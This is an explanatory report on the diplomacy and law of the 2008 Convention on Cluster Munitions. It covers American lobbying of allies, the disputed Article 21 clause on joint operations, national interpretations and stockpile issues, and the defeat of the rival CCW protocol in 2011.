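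The department expected at least 20 of its 25 NATO allies to sign, and did not tell embassies to talk them out of it. It expected a separate group, made up of Turkey, Greece, Romania, Finland, Latvia and Poland, not to sign. Embassies in those countries only had to confirm this. If the host government did plan to sign, they were to use the same points on Article 21 as the other embassies.

The US State Department sent Canada its own démarche on 26 November (*Demarche to Canada Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2008, cable 08STATE125628). Canadian officers often served inside American units, and Canada, unlike Australia and Britain, had not explained how it read Article 21. The department had information that the head of Canada's CCW delegation was lobbying for a narrow reading, while Canadian military lawyers favoured a broad one. It worried that Ottawa might announce the narrow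 reading at the signing ceremony, which it wrote "could result in serious consequences for U.S. military operations and planning". The department told its embassy to ask what Canada intended for training, planning, operations and embedded officers, and to offer talks with a team of American experts.

The United States stored cluster munitions in Italy, Spain and Qatar. The State Department instructed its embassies in Rome and Madrid to ask about continued storage and transit. The embassy in Doha had reported that the Qatari government might not know about the stockpile there and would probably want it removed if Qatar signed the treaty. The department agreed that the embassy should not raise the matter unless the Qataris did.

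The United States also kept cluster munitions in Norway, the treaty's chief sponsor, whose foreign ministry seemed not to know about them. In cable 08STATE125627, *Demarche to Norway Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), the US State Department told its Oslo embassy not to mention them to the ministry. It preferred to deal with the stock quietly through military channels, because publicity might affect other countries where it kept the weapons. By 17 December, Norway had raised the issue of the American munitions, and the United States removed them in the spring of 2010.

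The Norwegian instructions are franker about stigma than the general démarche. The department insisted in public and in private that the treaty could not bind states outside it. But it thought Norway might declare that it would refuse joint operations where cluster munitions could be used, and that other governments would then have to say the same or face criticism at home. The department expected domestic politics in allied countries to limit American options, regardless of what Article 21 permitted.

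### Afghanistan

American aircraft dropped 1,228 cluster bombs on Afghanistan between October 2001 and early 2002, releasing 248,056 bomblets, according to Human Rights Watch (2011). Afghanistan took no part in negotiating the ban. In February 2008 President Hamid Karzai and his foreign minister assured the American ambassador that Afghanistan would not join it.

Karzai changed his mind on the day of the signing and overruled the foreign minister. "Until this morning, Afghanistan was not going to be a signatory," Jawed Ludin, who led the Afghan delegation in Oslo, told Gibbs and Semple for *Afghanistan Signs Cluster Bomb Treaty* (2008). Ludin had met Soraj Ghulan Habib, a 17-year-old who had lost both legs to a cluster munition and asked for the ban on behalf of the Afghan people. A news report reproduced in CRIN's *CLUSTER BOMBS* (2008) credits Habib with helping to change the government's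 position. The decision surprised campaigners who had been lobbying Kabul for some time, and a week later parts of the Afghan foreign ministry still seemed unaware of it.

A senior Afghan official, speaking anonymously, told Gibbs and Semple that Washington had urged Karzai not to sign the ban. Human Rights Watch later wrote of "heavy pressure", and the Cluster Munition Coalition described a failed attempt to stop Afghanistan joining. The State Department's account confirms that the ambassador received assurances, so the two governments had clearly discussed the matter, but it does not include what the ambassador said to obtain them. The evidence supports the claim that the United States asked Afghanistan not to sign, but does not establish whether it applied stronger pressure.

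On 29 December 2008, the US State Department told its Kabul embassy to urge the Afghan government to take "full advantage of the flexibility" in Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (*Demarche to Afghanistan on Cluster Munitions*, cable 08STATE134777). The department wanted the Afghans to accept that the article allowed the United States to move cluster munitions through Afghanistan, store them there and potentially use them there. The embassy was to argue that a narrower reading would make it harder to protect American, Afghan and coalition soldiers. The department asked for a "low-profile approach" below ministerial level because air strikes were so sensitive in Afghan politics. Embassy staff were to discuss the "very small stockpile" in the country only if the Afghans raised it.

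When Afghanistan ratified the treaty in September 2011, Steve Goose, the arms director at Human Rights Watch, said that neither the United States nor any other force should use cluster munitions there again.

### Consultation or pressure?

American officials presented their approaches as ordinary consultation between allies. The US State Department's *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008, cable 08STATE125608) included press guidance for embassies, which were to say that cluster munitions were lawful weapons, that giving them up would endanger coalition soldiers, and that substitutes such as massed artillery could do more harm to civilians. A government whose troops fight beside others has an obvious interest in how a new treaty will affect that cooperation. Britain and Australia had themselves approached Washington to discuss it, and several NATO ambassadors supported Nuland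 with little sign of reluctance.

Washington's silence about the stockpiles is harder to reconcile with consultation. The United States asked Norway to consult it before taking any step that might disrupt cooperation, but kept the stockpiles secret from the Norwegian foreign ministry, which would have wanted to discuss them more than anything else.

The cables contain many requests and arguments, but the instructions of November and December attach no penalty to signing or to reading Article 21 narrowly. The warning to Canada of "serious consequences" referred to American operations. But the department marked that paragraph as releasable to Canada, and a Canadian official who heard the phrase might have taken it as more of a threat. Human Rights Watch treated Mull's remarks about relief missions as a threat, although on their face they were a poor prediction about the law. The Czech ambassador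 to NATO made the plainest threat in these documents, saying that the Czech Republic would leave the Oslo Process unless the draft changed.

It is unclear how much the lobbying achieved. Arms Control Today's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* concluded that the United States had pressured participants, and quoted a British diplomat who called the position of America's allies "delicate". But the Dublin conference refused to delete either paragraph, and the State Department itself attributed Article 21 to the firmness of the like-minded states. Several of those states had troops serving alongside Americans in Afghanistan, and would have wanted legal protection for their soldiers even without American lobbying.

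## The clause on joint operations in the cluster munition ban

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the clause that America's allies had sought, sets out how members should deal with states outside the treaty. Members still disagree about how much help they may give an ally that uses cluster munitions.

### What Article 21 requires and permits

Paragraph 1 requires each member to encourage other states to join the treaty. Paragraph 2 requires each member to tell the governments it cooperates with militarily about its obligations, promote the treaty's norms, and make its "best efforts" to discourage states outside the treaty from using cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such duty to discourage use.

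Paragraph 3 contains the permission the allies wanted. Despite the provisions of Article 1, members, their military personnel and their nationals may engage in military cooperation and operations with states outside the treaty that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Under paragraph 4, a member in a joint operation still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or itself stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is within its "exclusive control".

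Paragraph 4 of Article 21 does not mention the Article 1 ban on assisting or encouraging prohibited acts, which applies "under any circumstances". Most of the argument about Article 21 is over that omission.

### Why the landmine ban had no such clause

Weapons treaties had banned assistance for decades before the Dublin conference on cluster munitions. Corsi and Rogers (2008), in *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*, traced these bans back to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and found almost identical wording in the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines. They were students at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, writing for delegates to the conference, and they wanted the cluster munition treaty to keep the ban on assistance intact.

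Some governments had objected during the landmine negotiations that a ban on assistance would hamper joint operations, but their proposals to change it failed. Members later clarified what it meant through declarations and national laws. According to Corsi and Rogers, a general, informal understanding emerged that a member's forces could not:

- help plan the use of mines, or agree to rules of engagement that permitted it;
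- accept orders to use mines, or ask others to use them;
- train others to use mines, or guard, store or transport them;
- knowingly gain a military benefit from mines that others used.

Corsi and Rogers recommended the same approach for cluster munitions. Delegates in Dublin would leave Article 1 unchanged, record their shared understanding of "assist", and let each government clarify the details at home.

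America's allies wanted firmer protection for their soldiers because the new treaty would require members to back its prohibitions with criminal penalties. A soldier who helped an American mission that used cluster munitions might face prosecution.

The drafters had already loosened the ban on assistance slightly by removing the words "in any way", which appear in the landmine treaty. The cluster munition draft circulated in Lima in May 2007 included those words, but they were gone by the Vienna meeting that December.

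### The negotiations in Dublin

Borrie recounts that Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain pushed especially hard for their amendments at the preparatory conference in Wellington in February 2008. The chairman refused to negotiate on the text before the Dublin conference.

In Dublin, the conference president, Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, asked Swiss ambassador Christine Schraner Burgener to find a compromise on joint operations. She consulted fewer than 20 delegations because the subject was a central concern for only a few countries. In the first week, delegates gave up trying to write an exception into Article 1 and agreed to address joint operations in a separate article. By the second Tuesday, the allies were fairly satisfied that the text would protect their soldiers from prosecution.

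American bases on their territory posed a legal problem for some NATO members. France had no such bases, and Germany's agreements with Washington meant that it did not exercise legal jurisdiction over those on its soil. But Britain was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, although the United States controlled them in practice. If the United States was storing cluster munitions at any of these bases, Britain could be in violation as soon as the treaty bound it. Italy and NATO members in central and eastern Europe had similar concerns.

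Britain asked for a provision allowing members to "host" states that did what Article 1 prohibited. Schraner Burgener included it in her proposal at the end of the first week, and many delegations objected. Many of them had not taken part in her consultations and saw the provision as a way out of the treaty's prohibitions.

On the evening of Tuesday 27 May, Britain accepted O'Ceallaigh's version of paragraph 3, which did not mention hosting. The next day Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those its forces still had in service.

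That Wednesday the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' umbrella group, tried to have the scope of the ban on assistance defined more precisely. Its representatives met O'Ceallaigh with delegates from Britain and Canada, two of the toughest negotiators on the issue. Canada refused any further change. O'Ceallaigh feared that reopening the text could unravel the whole agreement, so he left it alone. The allies had also made concessions. Many had wanted a transition period in which they could keep using cluster munitions, but the final text did not include one.

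### The broad and narrow readings

On the broad reading, paragraph 3 overrides the ban on assistance because it sets aside "the provisions of Article 1", which include that ban, without distinguishing between them. Paragraph 4 then restores most of the Article 1 prohibitions for joint operations but not the ban on assistance, which suggests that the negotiators meant to allow assistance.

Canada said in June 2011 that it had accepted the text in Dublin on the understanding that paragraph 4 "expressly and fully delineates" the prohibited activities, according to *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011), a fact sheet by The Monitor, the campaigners' research service. Dutch ministers told their parliament in 2010 that paragraph 3 was an exception to Article 1, and paragraph 4 an exception to paragraph 3. The United States took the broadest view, telling Afghanistan in 2008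 that "military cooperation and operations" included all preparations for future operations. As a non-member, it had no formal say in what the treaty meant.

On the narrow reading, paragraph 3 allows a member to take part in a joint operation but not to help with a prohibited act. A member may fight beside a state that "might" use cluster munitions, and its soldiers do not break the law just by being there. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024) argued at the members' annual meeting that Articles 1 and 21 must have a coherent purpose, since a treaty cannot require members to discourage the use of a weapon and also allow them to encourage it. Ireland had similarly argued in 2009 that deliberate assistance was inconsistent with the duty to make best efforts to discourage use. The narrow reading also relies on the general rule of treaty law that states should interpret a treaty in light of its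 object and purpose.

The wording of paragraph 3 favours the broad reading, because the paragraph applies "notwithstanding" Article 1. There would be no reason to set Article 1 aside if the paragraph allowed only conduct that never counted as assistance. Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that "assist" is vague, and that governments wanted to be sure a soldier driving a supply truck for a coalition would not face prosecution. That explains why paragraph 3 might be needed, but it does not fully explain the word "notwithstanding".

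Paragraph 2 is an equally serious problem for the broad reading, because a government that sent officers to help plan an attack could hardly claim to have made its best efforts to discourage it. The record of the Dublin talks does not settle the matter either. Canada refused to clarify the ban on assistance, which suggests that it wanted room to give some kinds of help, but the opposition to the British hosting clause suggests that many delegations did not intend to permit foreign stockpiles.

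### How the readings apply in practice

Suppose a tanker pilot from a member state refuels an American bomber. If the pilot does not know the bomber is carrying cluster munitions, the refuelling is not a violation under either reading. If the pilot knows the bomber is on its way to drop them, the refuelling counts as deliberate assistance under the narrow reading but is allowed under the broad one, because the pilot neither uses the weapon nor requests its use. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Common Dreams (2009), warned that wide loopholes would let members "load and prime the gun, so long as they didn't pull the trigger".

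An infantry officer from a member state who is under fire may call for American air support and leave the choice of weapon to the Americans. Asking for cluster munitions by name is harder to justify, and the narrow reading forbids it because the officer would be encouraging a prohibited act. But paragraph 4 rules out an express request only when the choice is within the member's exclusive control, and here the Americans would decide. This limit covers few situations, because an officer with exclusive control over the choice would usually give an order rather than make a request. British ministers adopted the treaty's test for their own troops. New Zealand's law is simpler and bars members of its armed forces from expressly requesting the weapon.

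Exchange officers create a different problem. A Canadian officer commanding an American artillery battery, for example, might be ordered to fire cluster shells. Paragraph 4 forbids Canada to use cluster munitions itself, but a lawyer might argue that the United States is the user because the guns, shells and orders are American. The Cluster Munition Coalition counts accepting such an order as prohibited assistance. Portugal stated in 2010 that it would not use cluster munitions, no matter which country was in command. The Netherlands planned to impose "caveats", national limits on what its troops may do, when an operation's rules of engagement allowed cluster munitions. The defence minister said members of parliament could inspect them in confidence.

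On the broad reading of Article 21, American cluster munitions stored in Spain are not Spain's stockpile, because paragraph 4 only forbids a member to stockpile them "itself". But Article 3 separately requires members to destroy stocks under their jurisdiction or control, and paragraph 3 of Article 21 sets aside only Article 1. A member with legal authority over a foreign base on its territory may therefore have to get the munitions removed even if the broad reading is correct.

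The treaty defines "transfer" as requiring a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement across a border. American shells passing through a member's port remain American property, so their transit alone is not a transfer. The argument that the treaty prohibits transit therefore relies mainly on its ban on assistance.

### National laws and statements

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) counted at least 38 members and signatories that held the narrow view of assistance in joint operations. Four members, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, supported the broad view. France, the Netherlands and Spain said Article 21 permitted cooperation but did not specify what assistance it allowed. At least 34 members and signatories believed the treaty prohibited foreign stockpiles and transit. The four supporters of the broad view disagreed,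 as did the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden.

| State | National law | Position on assistance in joint operations | Does the treaty forbid foreign stocks and transit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2012 | The ban on assistance is subject to Article 21 | No |
| Canada | 2014 | Paragraph 4 fully lists the prohibited acts | No |
| Japan | 2009 | Supports the broad view, with little public explanation | No |
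| United Kingdom | 2010 | Troops may facilitate operations in which a partner might use the weapon | No |
| Ireland | 2008 | Deliberate assistance is prohibited | Yes |
| New Zealand | 2009 | Participation is allowed, but express requests are prohibited | Yes |
| Norway | 2008 | Cooperation does not authorise prohibited activities | Yes |

British law gives a person charged with certain offences a defence if the conduct took place during, or for the purposes of, an international military operation. Irish law also contains a protection for joint operations, but the Irish government said it was meant for assistance that is unintended or only remotely connected to a prohibited act.

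In 2011, Australia's defence department said the country's draft law would allow Australian personnel to help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, and to supply intelligence and logistical support for it. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the Oslo Process, resigned that year over his own government's draft law, which he thought would essentially allow Canada to "aid and abet" the continued use of the weapon. The Canadian parliament passed a law in 2014, and the Cluster Munition Coalition still lists Canada among the supporters of the broad reading.

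A few governments go further than the narrow reading requires. Guatemala said in 2009 that it would not take part in any military operation with states that use cluster munitions. Guatemala rarely fights alongside the United States, so this policy restricts it little. But the 38 supporters of the narrow reading also include a dozen NATO members, among them Norway, Belgium and the Czech Republic, so membership in the alliance evidently does not oblige a government to adopt the broad reading.

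The tally probably makes the narrow reading look more settled than it is. The Coalition campaigns for that reading, and the 38 are less than a third of all members and signatories. They include Montenegro, which told the Monitor in 2010 that helping to plan or carry out joint operations with states that engage in prohibited activities was not by itself assistance. They also include New Zealand and Sweden, though the Monitor called their positions ambiguous in 2011. The sources behind the tally date from 2009 to 2014. More than three dozen members have expressed no view on any of three disputed issues: assistance, transit and foreign stockpiles, and investment in producers.

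### American munitions in Britain and Germany

Britain joined the treaty without the hosting clause, so it had to decide what to do about American cluster munitions on its territory. British and American officials discussed them in May 2009, according to the leaked embassy cable that The Guardian published. Britain wanted the permanent stocks gone by 2013, but its officials would consider letting the United States bring others in temporarily for particular missions. One suggested finalising this arrangement only after Parliament had finished with ratification, to avoid complicating the debate.

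The United States removed its cluster munitions from British territory and Norway in 2010, although Britain reads Article 21 broadly and Norway reads it narrowly. The choice of reading therefore made little difference to existing stocks, but it could matter if the United States asked to bring cluster munitions back. The Cluster Munition Coalition thinks the United States may still store them in Italy, Japan and Spain, though Spain is among the 34 states that consider foreign stockpiles prohibited.

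German law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through German territory. Because of this law, the Coalition counted Germany as an opponent of transit for about a decade, although the German government had never issued an interpretive statement. In July 2024 German television journalists reported that the United States had been shipping cluster artillery shells to Ukraine from its depot at Miesau, in western Germany, since it began supplying them in July 2023. The shells crossed Germany and Poland on the way. A US Army spokesperson confirmed the shipments. Germany's defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm that American cluster munitions were in the country or had passed through it.

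The Cluster Munition Coalition removed Germany from its list of states opposed to transit, which fell from 35 to 34, and urged Berlin to clarify its position. Germany's lack of jurisdiction over American bases may excuse the depot, but it is a weaker excuse for the transit, because shells bound for Ukraine had to cross German territory outside the base. By declining to confirm the shipments, the government avoided having to say publicly whether they complied with German law.

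The shipments also went beyond the problem that the allies had described in Dublin. They had asked for protection for soldiers who might unwittingly help an American attack while serving in a coalition headquarters. Still, the phrase "military cooperation" could be broad enough to cover a supply route to a third country's army.

### Was wider membership worth the price?

Article 21 probably made it easier for several American allies to join, including Canada, which had refused to sign without legal protection for its soldiers. The Irish hosts knew they would have a treaty with or without Britain, but had reason to believe a British refusal would discourage other allies with stockpiles. Britain, Canada and Japan had all pressed for protection and later adopted the broad reading. They went on to destroy munitions containing about 42 million submunitions, nearly a quarter of the total that members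 have reported destroying.

Some of these countries might have joined without the clause. Britain, Canada and Japan all belong to the landmine ban, which has no equivalent of Article 21. The British government was under heavy pressure at home. On the opening day of the Dublin conference, several retired generals called in The Times for Britain to give up its remaining cluster munitions. The following week, Britain dropped its demand for a hosting clause and announced that it would accept a complete ban, both within about a day. A government so anxious to sign might have settled for a national declaration about joint operations, as Canada had done for landmines. Finland, which had lobbied with the other allies in Wellington, never joined, even with Article 21 in the treaty.

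The clause has apparently had few serious tests in combat. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use by any member since the treaty's adoption in 2008. The Cluster Munition Coalition does not name the United States as a user in any year from 2012 to mid-2025. If that record is complete, members' pilots and exchange officers did not have to decide in those years whether to help with an American cluster munition attack.

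The clause has caused more trouble in diplomacy. In discussions connected with the 2021 review conference, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Lithuania cited Article 21 to argue against condemning new use unequivocally, which was odd because the article requires members to discourage use of the weapon. In September 2024 the members did condemn any use "by any actor". A July 2026 working paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) proposed that members also discourage states outside the treaty from developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapon, since paragraph 2 of Article 21 requires them to discourage only its use.

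The negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban included no such clause. For cluster munitions, some ambiguity about joint operations seems a reasonable concession in return for the allies destroying their stockpiles, especially as the most troubling situations have been rare. Reading the article as permission for storage and transit is harder to justify, because the conference had refused Britain's request for a hosting clause. A provision limited to unintended or remote assistance, like the protection in Irish law, would have addressed the fear of prosecution while leaving less open to interpretation. But Canada might not have accepted it, since on the last day of negotiations it refused even to clarify the ban on assistance.

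## The rival cluster munition protocol defeated in 2011

While the Oslo treaty was gaining members, the United States was promoting a rival instrument in Geneva. The proposed sixth protocol to the CCW would have banned older cluster munitions and let states keep newer ones under certain conditions. Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea gave it at least tacit support. The CCW decides by consensus, so the protocol failed in November 2011 when some 50 states refused to accept it.

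### From the American reversal to the chair's draft

In June 2007, the United States responded to the Oslo Process by calling for talks in the CCW. According to Article 36, these talks made little progress before 2010 because most members were occupied with the Oslo treaty. A draft of November 2008 allowed a transition period of up to 20 years and satisfied almost no one. Human Rights Watch (2008) reported that France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain, Russia and India all cited serious problems with it.

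The 2009 draft contained two technical tests that remained in later versions. A munition could pass by having safeguards, such as a mechanism to destroy submunitions that fail to explode. It could also pass by leaving no more than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded, the limit in a 2008 Pentagon policy. The Arms Control Association noted that critics thought failure-rate tests were inaccurate.

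Jesus "Gary" Domingo of the Philippines, who became chair of the talks in 2010, proposed an outright ban on certain munitions made before 1980. Several large stockpilers could accept this, and the talks sped up. But Austria, Mexico and Norway complained that the text never included their objections. On 20 July 2011 they submitted an alternative draft, which used more general language and left cluster munitions undefined. They said that the draft did not represent their national positions and that only such vague language could accommodate both camps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain*.

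The alternative had little support. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) thought it better than Domingo's text but would not support it, since a ban already existed. Two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, urged Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to resist the alternative. The last preparatory session ended in August without agreement, and Domingo's draft went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 14 November.

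### What the draft would have done

The protocol's main provisions divided cluster munitions by date of manufacture. As soon as the protocol bound them, states would have had to stop using munitions made before 1 January 1980 and take them out of service. These provisions appear in Domingo's text of June 2011 (United Nations, *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions*, 2011) and in amendments of 23 November (United Nations, *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, 2011).

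A state could keep a later munition if its submunitions had one safeguard. The safeguard could be a mechanism that destroyed or neutralised a dud, a component such as a battery that ran down and left it inert, or a second fuse that worked as a self-destruct device. A munition without a safeguard could still qualify if no more than 1 percent of its submunitions failed to explode "across the range of intended operational environments". The protocol also made exceptions for some weapons designed to hit ships, runways or single targets.

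Munitions that passed the 1 percent failure-rate test had been outside the protocol since September 2010, after an American request. On 18 November, during the conference, the negotiators brought them back under the protocol, which would still permit them but require states to report how they measured the failure rate. Campaigners were unimpressed by this American concession, since it only restored an earlier arrangement and the weapons remained legal to use. Human Rights Watch also objected, in its *Cluster Munition Coalition Analysis of CCW Draft Protocol VI on Cluster Munitions* (2011), that failure rates in tests are always much lower than in combat.

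The protocol would have banned munitions that failed both tests and fell under none of the exceptions. But a state could have deferred the ban on using and keeping them for eight years after the protocol entered into force, and for four more by notifying the UN. During those years it could have used them only with a senior commander's approval, and only to defend its territory or meet obligations under existing security agreements. Human Rights Watch thought the limit on purpose was hardly a restriction, since it would have allowed use in joint operations such as the war in Afghanistan.

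Under the draft protocol, states could not defer the rules on transfers. They could not transfer any cluster munition made before 1980. They could transfer one made in the 1980s only if it met the technical standards and went to a partner under an existing security agreement. Munitions made from 1990 onwards only had to meet the standards.

| Subject | Draft protocol, 23 November 2011 | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
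|---|---|---|
| Munitions made before 1980 | Banned | Banned |
| Later munitions | Allowed with one safeguard or a failure rate of 1 percent or less | Banned |
| Weapons outside the rules | Those with fewer than ten heavy submunitions that each seek a single target and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivating features | The same |
| Delay before the ban on use applies | Up to 12 years for later munitions that fail the standards | None |
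| Transfers | Allowed for later munitions that meet the standards, with an extra condition for those made in the 1980s | Banned, except for purposes such as destruction |
| Destroying stocks | A date for starting but none for finishing | Eight years, with extensions possible |
| Clearing contaminated land | Ten years, renewable by notification | Ten years, with extensions if members agree |
| Helping others to break the rules | No ban | Banned, though members dispute how this applies in joint operations |

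William Lietzau, a Pentagon official, argued that the Oslo treaty did not ban all cluster munitions either, citing the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS shells. The draft protocol would also have allowed such shells, but they form a narrow category. Unlike the Oslo treaty, the draft would have allowed any munition with a single safeguard, however many submunitions it scattered.

### The case for binding the largest stockpilers

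On the opening day, Spector, the head of the American delegation, argued in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011) that states not in a position to join the Oslo treaty held 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions, and that the protocol offered the only chance of placing those states under binding rules. The United States had more than 6 million cluster munitions, and the 1980 rule alone would have prohibited over 2 million of them, containing more than 100 million submunitions. Spector said the rule on safeguards would eventually prohibit millions more, the vast majority of America's remaining operational stocks.

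Spector added that the 1980 rule would prohibit more cluster munitions in the United States than the Oslo treaty had in all its member states together. This is probably true for containers, since members have declared about 1.5 million in total. The claim is much weaker for submunitions, which do the damage. According to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks* (2011), Germany had held 67 million and Britain 39 million, so those two members alone had given up about as many submunitions as the 1980 rule would have prohibited in the United States.

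Other holdouts also expected to lose weapons. Russia said the protocol would ban millions of its munitions and cost producers billions of dollars. Ukraine had inherited 700,000 tons of cluster munitions from the Soviet Union, and its delegate said the protocol would immediately prohibit more than 60 percent of them. Spector had earlier said only that the share was more than a third.

Éric Danon, the French ambassador, chaired the committee that revised the draft, and France was a party to the Oslo treaty. He estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many munitions as that treaty alone. He denied that regulating a weapon makes it legitimate, arguing that capping gas emissions does not mean approving of pollution up to the cap. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because if most countries had already outlawed the gas, a new agreement among them to permit some of it would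 surely look like a retreat.

Israel had a better answer to the charge that the protocol would lower standards. Its delegate said that the general rules of war were the only limits on cluster munitions for countries outside the Oslo treaty, so the protocol could only add to them. It would also have forced those countries to modernise their arsenals at considerable expense. The draft also stated that it did not affect the obligations of Oslo members, so Britain and France would have remained bound by the full ban.

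### A weaker treaty after a stronger one

Opponents of the protocol doubted that it would eliminate weapons that anyone still wanted. Steve Goose of the Cluster Munition Coalition told the conference that munitions made before 1980, by then at least 31 years old, were reaching the end of their shelf life, and that newer models made up the bulk of the stocks in Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea. He called most of the supporters' figures random and unfounded. The United States presumably knew the size of its own stockpile, but calculating its share of the world total required estimates of other countries' arsenals. Goose also said that the protocol required much less of the United States than its existing policy did. However, a future administration could change a policy more easily than it could leave a treaty.

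Newer munitions also had a poor record. Neil Buhne of the UN Development Programme said that many, if not most, of the unexploded submunitions found in Kosovo appeared to be exempt under Domingo's text. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* quotes the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt as saying that, in return for restrictions on old stock, the draft asked Oslo members for a "seal of approval for continued use" of the rest.

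The order of the two treaties made this worse. The CCW had adopted weak restrictions on landmines a year before the 1997 ban, but the cluster munition ban came before the proposed protocol. Ecuador's delegate said that the protocol would be the first new instrument of humanitarian law to offer less protection than an existing one, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012). If Oslo members had joined a consensus to adopt a permissive protocol, any government that wanted to deny that a general ban was emerging in customary law could have cited their consent as evidence.

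Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the conference that the CCW could usefully agree on rules for states that were not ready to join the Oslo treaty, provided the rules complemented that treaty. He accepted that the 1980 rule should lead to the destruction of old munitions. But the draft would have let states use all later munitions for up to 12 years, and those with a single safety feature indefinitely, although such weapons often failed.

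Kellenberger also expected the protocol to encourage long-term investment in new munitions with only one safety mechanism. This danger was more concrete than the loss of stigma, because a government that had spent heavily on replacement weapons would have a reason to keep them for decades. The ICRC saw the cost of modernising, which Israel counted as a benefit, as part of the problem.

Ireland, which had hosted the Dublin negotiations, was more willing to compromise. It called Domingo's text an acceptable basis for negotiation but objected to the long deferral and to limiting the immediate ban to munitions made before 1980. It would join a protocol only if the text was compatible with the Oslo treaty and reduced civilian casualties in practice. The government repeated this position to parliament the following February, saying it had seen value in strong commitments for countries that could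 not yet join the ban (Oireachtas, 2012). Ireland did not sign the joint statement that defeated the protocol.

States did not divide over the protocol as they had over joint operations. Canada and Australia both read Article 21 broadly, but Canada said the draft authorised weapons known to harm civilians and advised the conference to put the subject aside, while Australia was willing to work with the text. Germany was also willing, though it wanted a total ban on transfers and an explicit path to the Oslo standard.

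Some holdouts also resisted the protocol. Pakistan considered the 1980 date arbitrary and said the technical rules could give some countries commercial advantages. It never had to decide whether to block the protocol, because other states blocked it first.

### Pressure on European governments

On 17 November, the fourth day of the conference, the European Parliament called on EU members not to adopt, endorse or ratify any CCW protocol that allowed the use of cluster munitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition welcomed the resolution as a strong message in *European Parliament urges members not to endorse new law* (2011). The Parliament also asserted that signatories of the Oslo treaty had a legal duty to oppose the draft. It could not enforce this view, and France defended the protocol until the last day.

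Norway had already asked other members of the Oslo treaty whether a member could, without violating its existing obligations, support a protocol that might allow the use, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Britain held that negotiating in the CCW was contrary to neither the letter nor the spirit of Article 21, according to its *UK Intervention on Other Implementation Issues*.

On 7 November, a week before the conference, a group of peers and MPs met Alistair Burt, the minister responsible for disarmament, to object to the draft. The same day the Labour MP Martin Caton signed a motion against it, which eventually had 36 signatures. Article 36's *Assessment of UK position in relation to draft Protocol VI* (2011) reported that Caton then opened a Commons debate on 9 November, in which the minister David Lidington said that Britain was still "a long way" from seeing an acceptable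 protocol.

The House of Lords debated the subject the next day. Lord Hannay, a former British ambassador to the UN, said that the protocol would ban some "antique" munitions and legitimise modern ones. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cluster Munitions* (2011), a copy of the official debate, Lord Howell replied for the government that the antique weapons were often the nastiest and that 85 to 90 percent of stocks were outside the Oslo treaty. But he promised that Britain would sign nothing that undermined the existing ban. Another peer, Lord Elton, went to Geneva and spoke against the draft on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition.

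Britain had supported negotiating on the draft earlier in the year, but Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol* reports that Britain said nothing in the official sessions of the review conference. Article 36 had helped organise opposition to the protocol and had reason to claim success, but the UN record of the final meeting also contains no British statement. The timing suggests that Parliament caused the change. Still, Britain did not join the states that rejected the text, so the United States lost a prominent supporter but did not face another declared opponent.

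### The last afternoon

Opposition grew during the conference. At the start, Costa Rica delivered a joint statement, endorsed by 29 states, that there was no consensus on the draft. Danon's committee then produced revised texts on 18 and 22 November. These added passages from the Oslo treaty and a mention of prohibitions to an existing promise to "endeavour" to agree on comprehensive provisions later. In *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, Goose (2011) called the first round of changes minimal in number and marginal in substance.

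The conference met to adopt its final documents at 4.30 p.m. on Friday 25 November, and the first proposed decision was to adopt the protocol. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), Spector then proposed amendments to meet the complaint that the text authorised the use of cluster munitions. The main change was to delete the word "use" from the articles on both older and newer munitions, along with the conditions on use during the deferral period, so that the protocol would regulate only matters other than use.

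Oddly, the amendments removed the prohibitions on use along with the language that might have implied permission to use cluster munitions. States would have had to take munitions made before 1980 out of service, but the protocol would have placed almost no limits on how they used the ones they could keep. One minor rule would still have barred states from using the excepted anti-ship, anti-runway and single-target munitions for any other purpose. Danon described the change as a genuine and very important concession, since some delegations had asked for the conditions on use to be removed.

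Costa Rica asked for time to discuss the proposal, and the conference president, the Bulgarian diplomat Gancho Ganev, suspended the meeting for 50 minutes. When it resumed, Costa Rica's delegate, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, read a statement for 50 states, including his own. They regretted receiving amendments only hours before the end of the conference. He said the new text would permit the continued production of munitions that caused unacceptable harm and would not prohibit or regulate any form of use. It therefore lacked consensus.

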